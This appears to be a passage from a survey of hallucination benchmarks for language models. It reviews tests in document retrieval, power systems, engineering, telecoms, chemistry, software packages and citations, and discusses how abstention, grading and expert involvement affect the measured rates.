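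AbstentionBench tests whether a model recognises badly formed questions, while abstention on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience shows whether it declines well-formed questions when it doesn't know the answer. A model could recognise every badly formed question and still make up a figure when asked for the heating value of coke. AbstentionBench also counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions, and its grader model matched human labels on only 88% of a sample, so small differences between models don't mean much.

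### Absent facts in supplied documents

A model that works from documents has to recognise when the answer isn't in them. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced a test of this called RIKER. Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, first created a database of fictional people, leases and jobs, then used templates to generate leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. Because the documents were generated from the database, a program could mark every answer without a grader model.

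Half of the questions in the main hallucination test were about facts in the documents. The rest were about people who didn't appear in any document or details that a document didn't contain, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. Ten models answered four sets of 300 questions, each eight times, using documents totalling about 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Present facts found | Absent facts invented |
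|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 45.0% |
| Granite-4-Small | 67.5% | 54.5% |

GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally good at finding facts, but DeepSeek invented absent facts eight times as often. Roig concludes that finding facts and not inventing them are distinct abilities. That is true of the strongest models, where a test of finding facts alone would not have shown a large difference. Across all the models in the table, though, those that found fewer facts also tended to invent more.

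Reporting both figures prevents a model from doing well just by refusing to answer. These results apply only to documents of similar length. In Roig's wider test, GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10% of the questions about facts missing from the documents when given 32,000 tokens of text, and to 79% when given 200,000.

### Doubt in longer texts

In a longer answer, a model can express doubt about one claim and state the next as fact. This helps the reader only if the doubt falls on the false claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 5 are false, and hedges 5 of them. If 4 of the hedged claims are false, a reader who checks those 5 will find most of the errors. If only 1 is false, the reader will waste time checking 4 true claims and trust 4 false ones. Both cases have the same number of errors and hedged claims.

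A tester has to keep hedged claims and compare how often they are false with how often unhedged claims are. Claim checkers often don't do this. The HalluHard extractor, for example, skips expressions of doubt.

A model can also show doubt by being less specific. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "sometime in autumn" when it doesn't know the exact date of a birthday. They suggest a model should give the most useful answer that meets a confidence threshold t. For the heat content of coke, that might be "about 25 million Btu per short ton". This is more natural than attaching a percentage to every statement, but it is harder to grade, because the tester has to decide how much detail the reader needed.

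Another approach is to ask the model about its claims afterwards. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models write answers, then asked each model whether selected sentences from its answers contained hallucinations. They measured the results by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model rates a random false sentence as more likely to be a hallucination than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

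The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 for short answers to trivia questions, but only 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences from long answers. Even at 0.68, about one pair in three was ranked in the wrong order. The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and extra training on the task helped only a little.

Answer length may not be the only reason for the gap. The long answers also covered different subjects, and their false sentences were harder to identify. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the sentences using web search. In a check with deliberately inserted errors, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Labelling mistakes would lower the AUC even if the model being tested judged its own sentences perfectly.

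However, label errors can't explain everything, because another method did much better on long answers with labels from the same source. Obeso and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes, to flag invented names, dates and references. The simplest probes, which leave the model unchanged, reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87. The task was slightly different, since the probes classified single details instead of sentences, but the model's internal activity clearly contains signs of error that don't appear in its answers when someone asks it.

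Those signs may not amount to self-knowledge. A probe trained on one model was nearly as good at spotting errors in text from other models, usually within 0.02 to 0.04. The probe may therefore be detecting typical features of invented details more than gaps in that particular model's knowledge.

### Counting both kinds of error

A model's hallucination rate may fall because its judgement improves or because it answers fewer questions. In a test on SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop a model and make it abstain whenever the risk of hallucination seemed high. They published how many questions each model attempted and how many of those it answered correctly. The table converts their results for three models into shares of all questions.

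| Model | False answers before | False answers with the probe | Right answers before | Right answers with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.9% | 9.5% | 21.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.4% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 75.0% | 9.9% | 4.4% | 1.3% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe removed 83% of the false answers but also 55% of the right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the use. A wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a missing one, while someone looking for ideas might prefer more answers and check them later. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too large for practical use.

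With the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 19.1% of the questions, giving right answers to 9.6% of all questions and false answers to 9.5%. If it had cut its attempts to that level at random, it would have given about 5.3% right answers and 13.8% false ones. The probe did pick out the riskier answers, but most of the fall in false answers came from answering fewer questions.

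## Tests built for engineering, chemistry, software and citations

In most of the tests so far, a person or a grader model judges whether an answer is true. In technical fields, a program can also check answers by calculating the voltages in a power grid, finding the groups of atoms in a molecule, or looking up whether a software package or research paper exists. Tests that use such checks have found kinds of fabrication that multiple-choice tests would miss.

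### Power systems

For *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) manually wrote 200 questions about electricity grids and had ten models answer them in free text, without tools. They used solvers (programs that work out the electrical state of a network) to calculate the numerical reference answers. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 replies without knowing which model had written them, and agreed on 97.9% before discussing the rest.

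| Type of question (40 each) | What the model has to do | Correct, ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Calculate a value or find the best design | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Topology | Say which parts of the network are connected | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Constraints | Find every limit that the network breaks | 21.8% | 62.5% |
| False premise | Check an assumption in the question | 55.3% | 87.5% |
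| Abstention | Decide whether there is enough information | 58.8% | 87.5% |

The ten models averaged 39.4%, partly because they include small ones such as Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 73.5%.

Many of the failures may not be fabrication. For example, a voltage that is 3% off counts as wrong, but it could result from a calculation error. The clearest evidence of fabrication comes from 21 abstention questions that can't be answered. One gives the size of the voltage at each end of a line in a power grid and asks which way active power flows. The direction depends on the relative timing of the two alternating voltages, which the question doesn't give. The models handled 41% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 78% of the 19 answerable ones. The prompt didn't encourage them to abstain or challenge the question.

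A multiple-choice version would need a "cannot be determined" option to avoid forcing an unsupported answer, but this would be a hint, like the printed "none" in the tests by Eltahir and colleagues.

The false-premise questions also need free-text answers. In one, a power line has failed and an unreliable report suggests that part of the network is cut off. The model is asked how much temporary generation that part needs. It should first check whether another line still reaches that part, but four multiple-choice answers, all power ratings, would imply that some generation is needed. Eight of the 40 questions have valid premises, so a model can't do well by objecting to every premise.

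Many of the topology errors came from recalling a network's connections incorrectly. GPT-5.4 could usually reason about a network when it was given the connections. Thirty of the 40 topology questions are about standard test networks, whose connections are published but not listed in the question. GPT-5.4 answered 63% of these correctly, and 97% when Chowdhury and colleagues supplied the connections. The other ten questions already listed the connections, and it answered 90% of them correctly.

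A solver also helped with design. In a separate set of 40 problems, GPT-5.4 had to choose where to place small generators. It found the best placement in 20% of cases on its own and in 70% when it could use the solver to test ten candidates over five rounds. Much of the gain came from the solver, since a simple rule of thumb with the same ten tests reached 55%.

### Engineering calculations

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 templates for exam-style problems in five branches of engineering. The problems supply all their data, so a model has little to invent. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, writes the question, and calculates the answer and every intermediate value. A checking program can then compare a model's working with the correct working, using a grader model only for steps it can't match.

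The latest version tests eleven models, which scored between 81% and 99% on final answers. Experts read 137 wrong answers from four of these models, with three experts to each answer. They gave each answer the first label that applied from a list of errors running from hallucination, the most fundamental, down to calculation.

| Experts' label | Share of 411 readings |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 63.5% |
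| Wrong formula or principle | 17.8% |
| Wrong set-up or assumption | 9.0% |
| Wrong sign or unit | 2.9% |
| Hallucination | 1.7% |
| No error | 5.1% |

The experts gave the hallucination label only to answers from gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the eleven models, and a majority agreed on that label for only three answers. A wrong number stated as fact is still a hallucination in the broad sense, but counting all 137 answers as fabrications would overstate the experts' majority count by a factor of more than 40. It would also include seven answers in which most of the experts found no error.

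This result doesn't apply to questions that test recall. A question asking for the volume of a chemical reactor normally gives the flow rate and the reaction rate, but the coke question gives no data.

Checking the working also showed that 23% of Qwen3-235B's correct answers contained at least one calculation that didn't follow from the numbers in it. An expert examined 189 flagged errors of this kind and confirmed 171. Multiple choice would hide even more of these errors, because a model with a slightly wrong result can pick the nearest option.

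### Telecommunications

Telecommunications has many tests, but several of the best known are multiple-choice, so they can't record an invented answer. For example, *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling* (2026) uses two multiple-choice benchmarks from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body.

*MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests models with both multiple-choice and long-answer questions, drawn from the standards of 3GPP, the organisation that specifies how mobile networks work. A language model wrote 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o wrote a separate set of long-answer questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the long answers from 0 to 100 against a list of what each should contain.

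| Model | Multiple choice, correct | Long answers, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 75.4 |
| Phi 4 | 83.7% | 61.1 |
| Nemotron 70B | 81.8% | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.8% | 45.4 |

The same models rank best and worst of these four in both formats, but the middle two, Phi 4 and Nemotron, swap places. Phi 4 is slightly ahead on multiple choice and 11 points behind on long answers. Extra training on telecoms material raised a small Llama model's multiple-choice score from about 73% to 85%, but its long answers were hardly any closer to the reference answers in wording or meaning.

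This is weak evidence about the effect of format, because the two sets contain different questions. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on the long answers, since it wrote the questions and a smaller model from the same family marked the replies. The long-answer score doesn't measure fabrication either, because an answer could lose marks for inventing a procedure or for leaving one out. To measure fabrication, Kumar and colleagues would need to check each claim against the standards.

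The multiple-choice results do show that models struggle with exact values. All nine models scored lowest on questions from the 3GPP group responsible for radio performance, whose documents contain many numerical limits. GPT-4o got 71% of these right, compared with 86% overall. The standards also change with each release, and general-purpose models often mix details from different versions. A wrong answer can therefore be a real value from another release rather than an invented one.

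### Invented chemistry behind correct answers

In chemistry, a model can make things up in its reasoning and still reach a correct answer. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before naming or drawing a molecule. It focuses on claims about functional groups, small arrangements of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid, that largely determine how a molecule reacts.

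The check works like this:

1. A program extracts each functional group that the model mentions in its reasoning.
2. Chemistry software searches for that group in the molecule in the question, the molecule in the model's answer and, where there is one, the reference molecule.
3. If the group is in none of them, the claim counts as fabricated.

This rule is lenient, because a group that appears only in the model's wrong answer counts as supported. Even so, the most reliable of the four released models fabricated about 14% of its claims. In one example, the model Chem-R gave the right molecule, but its reasoning mentioned nitrogen atoms that the molecule doesn't contain.

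Chem-R answered 3,300 questions that asked for a molecule matching a written description. It got 41% exactly right, and about 31% of those correct answers came with at least one fabricated claim. Fabricated claims were almost equally common with right and wrong answers. A multiple-choice test, or a short-answer test that checks only the final molecule, would give all the correct answers full marks.

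The researchers also measured fabrication at successive stages of Chem-R's training:

| Stage | Claims that were fabricated |
|---|---|
| Original general-purpose model | 34.7% |
| After training on worked chemistry examples | 22.1% |
| After rewards for correct final answers | 22.6% |
| After rewards for correct answers with no fabricated groups | 4.3% |

The reward for correct answers didn't depend on accurate reasoning, and the fabrication rate barely changed. The last stage withheld the reward for a correct answer if the reasoning contained a fabricated group. This cut the rate by about four-fifths without lowering performance on the tasks. But the researchers used the same kind of check for the reward and the measurement, so the model may not have improved as much on claims that the software doesn't test, such as why a reaction happens.

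Li and colleagues also investigated how false reasoning can lead to a right answer. They took correct responses and swapped a functional group in the reasoning for a wrong one, which made 5% of the answers wrong. The same swap in the question made 41% wrong. The model apparently relied much more on the question than on its own statements about it. But the reasoning still had some use, because damaging the partial molecular structures that Chem-R had drafted in it changed more answers than damaging the names of the functional groups.

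These results suggest that a chemist can't reliably decide whether to trust an answer by checking the functional groups mentioned in the reasoning, because a mistake in those groups is only weak evidence that the final molecule is wrong.

### Software that doesn't exist

In programming, the request itself can contain false information. HalluHard's coding questions ask for ordinary help, but *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) contains 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some of these name a software package that nobody has published, while others ask for something mathematically impossible. The paper also includes 91 similar requests that can be satisfied, to catch models that refuse too readily.

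On average, the 17 open-weight models tested wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the other replies were sensible, such as corrections to misspelled package names. The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled.

One prompt asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a made-up JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, examples, a list of settings and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. A multiple-choice question asking which package loads settings from a file would probably fail to detect this error, because a model could choose the real package, dotenv, and still invent instructions for the fake one when a user mentioned it.

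When a model invents the name of a software package, code that relies on it can fail to run. An attacker can also publish harmful software under a name that models tend to invent, then wait for developers to install it.

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks. The smallest models, with up to 7 billion parameters, fabricated on 84% of the theoretically impossible requests, and those with at least 80 billion did so on 32%. For plausible names that don't exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. Part of the difference may come from the compressed form in which the researchers ran the smaller models, but that doesn't explain why the large ones still did so badly on names. The results also varied by type of software:

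| Nonexistent item in the request | Fabrication, all models | Fabrication, five largest |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript package (npm) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python package | 63% | 50% |
| Java component | 33% | 15% |

A famous impossibility result appears in many textbooks, so a model has many chances to learn it. No text lists all the packages that don't exist, and a model may be unable to tell an invented name from a real one that it rarely saw in training. But JavaScript had the highest hallucination rate despite being one of the most widely used languages, so sparse training text can't be the whole explanation. Its package catalogue is so large that almost any sensible name may seem believable.

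Fabrication rates also varied with the wording of the request. Requests for an example for "our internal docs" led to fabrication 64% of the time, compared with 44% for those that began "Quick question" and 43% for those from someone learning the language. Wording that suggests routine work may imply that somebody has already checked that the package exists. The evidence for an effect of wording is only suggestive, because each request appeared with one kind of wording and there were only 23 to 32 requests of each kind. The 21-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 34 points. Giving the models every request in every wording would show whether the wording itself makes a difference.

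Automatic checks can catch some of these errors. About 47% of the fabricated responses used something that doesn't exist, so the code would fail to install or compile. Another 43% would run but included false descriptions of what the code did. For example, a program might correctly count the different items in a stream of data but be described in its comments as using a fixed amount of memory, which is impossible for an exact count.

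Looking up a name in a catalogue doesn't always catch a hallucination. One model recommended a software package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. A package with that name exists, but it does something unrelated.

Checking against a catalogue also doesn't show whether a model warned the user. Dasu and colleagues used a grader model for this, and it matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses. They counted a response as fabrication even if it warned that the package might not exist before writing the code. Such responses made up 19% of the fabrications, so the overall rate would fall from 54% to about 44% under Kim and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires the model to express confidence. Dasu and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, whose rates could be quite different.

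### Citations to papers that don't exist

Databases of research papers allow a similar check on citations. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and mid-sized models for papers on about 100 topics. A program compared the 69,557 citations with three large databases and scored each citation out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a real paper. Any citation scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated.

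By this measure, the models hallucinated 26.6% of citations in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that training text explains the differences between fields, since AI researchers put much of their work online for free while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. The models also did worse when asked for recent papers than for long-established ones (74.1% against 55.0%), which fits this explanation because fewer texts mention recent papers.

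These rates overstate the share of cited papers that the models made up. About 58% of the "hallucinated" citations scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a model with web search check 75 citations from that range, and 71 were real. They probably had a shortened title, a missing author or the wrong year. Counting everything above 65 as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. Only 6% of the citations classed as hallucinated resembled no paper in the databases. The rates for each field use the strict threshold, so part of the gap between AI and structural engineering could come from citations with small mistakes.

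However, the study's field rates probably understate how often models made errors when recalling papers. Some prompts only asked them to pick five papers from a list, much as in a multiple-choice test. The overall rate of 41.7% almost certainly includes these easier prompts, because it is below the rates for both recent and established papers. The field rates probably include them too.

The instructions may also have encouraged models to invent citations, because they required at least eight papers but allowed only those the model was confident existed. A model that could name only five such papers had to break one of the two rules. In a separate comparison, the prompts explicitly told models not to cite papers, and the models gave no citations. Naser concludes from this that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

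Repeating the request helped identify real citations. Citations that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real paper 29% of the time, and those it gave at least twice matched 89% of the time. Agreement between models helped more, with 16.5% of the titles cited by a single model being real, compared with 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Filtering this way favours famous papers and may discard a real but obscure one that could be what a specialist needs. It also checks only that the paper exists, while HalluHard checks whether the source supports the claim as well.

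### What experts add and what they cost

A test can look objective and still measure the wrong thing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) give an example from their own work in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. They compared expert answers with GPT-3.5's on 64 questions about voting rules and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions, but the researchers wrote the medical questions themselves and brought in a physician only to answer them.

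They then calculated a "total hallucination score", which in this case came down to

score = factual claims per 100 words − references to evidence

On the medical questions, the physician made 14.9 claims per 100 words and gave no references, for a score of 14.9. When the researchers asked what sources he would cite if he had to, he answered "med school". GPT-3.5 made 5.0 claims per 100 words and got 1.8 for references, which gave it a score of 3.2. Taken literally, these scores mean the physician hallucinated nearly five times as much as the model.

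Norman and colleagues conclude that experts should take part from the start. A physician could have told them early on that doctors don't cite sources when talking to patients. But more basically, the formula doesn't measure whether claims are true, so it would penalise any accurate answer with many facts and few references. The expert did score better than the model on the voting questions, but this doesn't prove that early involvement was the reason, because the subject changed too and there was only one expert in each field.

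EngTrace provides stronger evidence for using experts. Three language models screened its 150 templates and passed 147, but a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those 147 in the first round. The experts also caught every faulty template that Gull and colleagues had planted to test them. A benchmark whose questions only language models have checked, such as the multiple-choice part of MM-Telco, could contain similar unnoticed errors.

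The main objection is cost. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that experts often charge several hundred dollars an hour, and that questions from one field are of little use even in a closely related one. They reply that the expense is tiny compared with the cost of training a model. They also say that everyone can reuse the questions until the science or the law changes, but this is too optimistic for public questions, which later models may see in training. Artificial Analysis dropped the questions it had published when it updated AA-Omniscience.

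High costs also keep expert-written tests small. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. With 40 questions, as in each category of PS-HalluBench, that is about 15 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 160 questions. GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% on the false-premise questions and GPT-5.1 scored 85%, a difference of one question. A set this small can expose a serious weakness, such as answering when information is missing, but it can't rank models with similar scores.

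Templates let experts produce more questions for the same work. EngTrace used 150 templates to give each model 2,250 problems, and changing the numbers makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering old answers. But 15 versions of the same reactor problem still test one piece of engineering, so Gull and colleagues base their margins of error on the number of templates, not problems.
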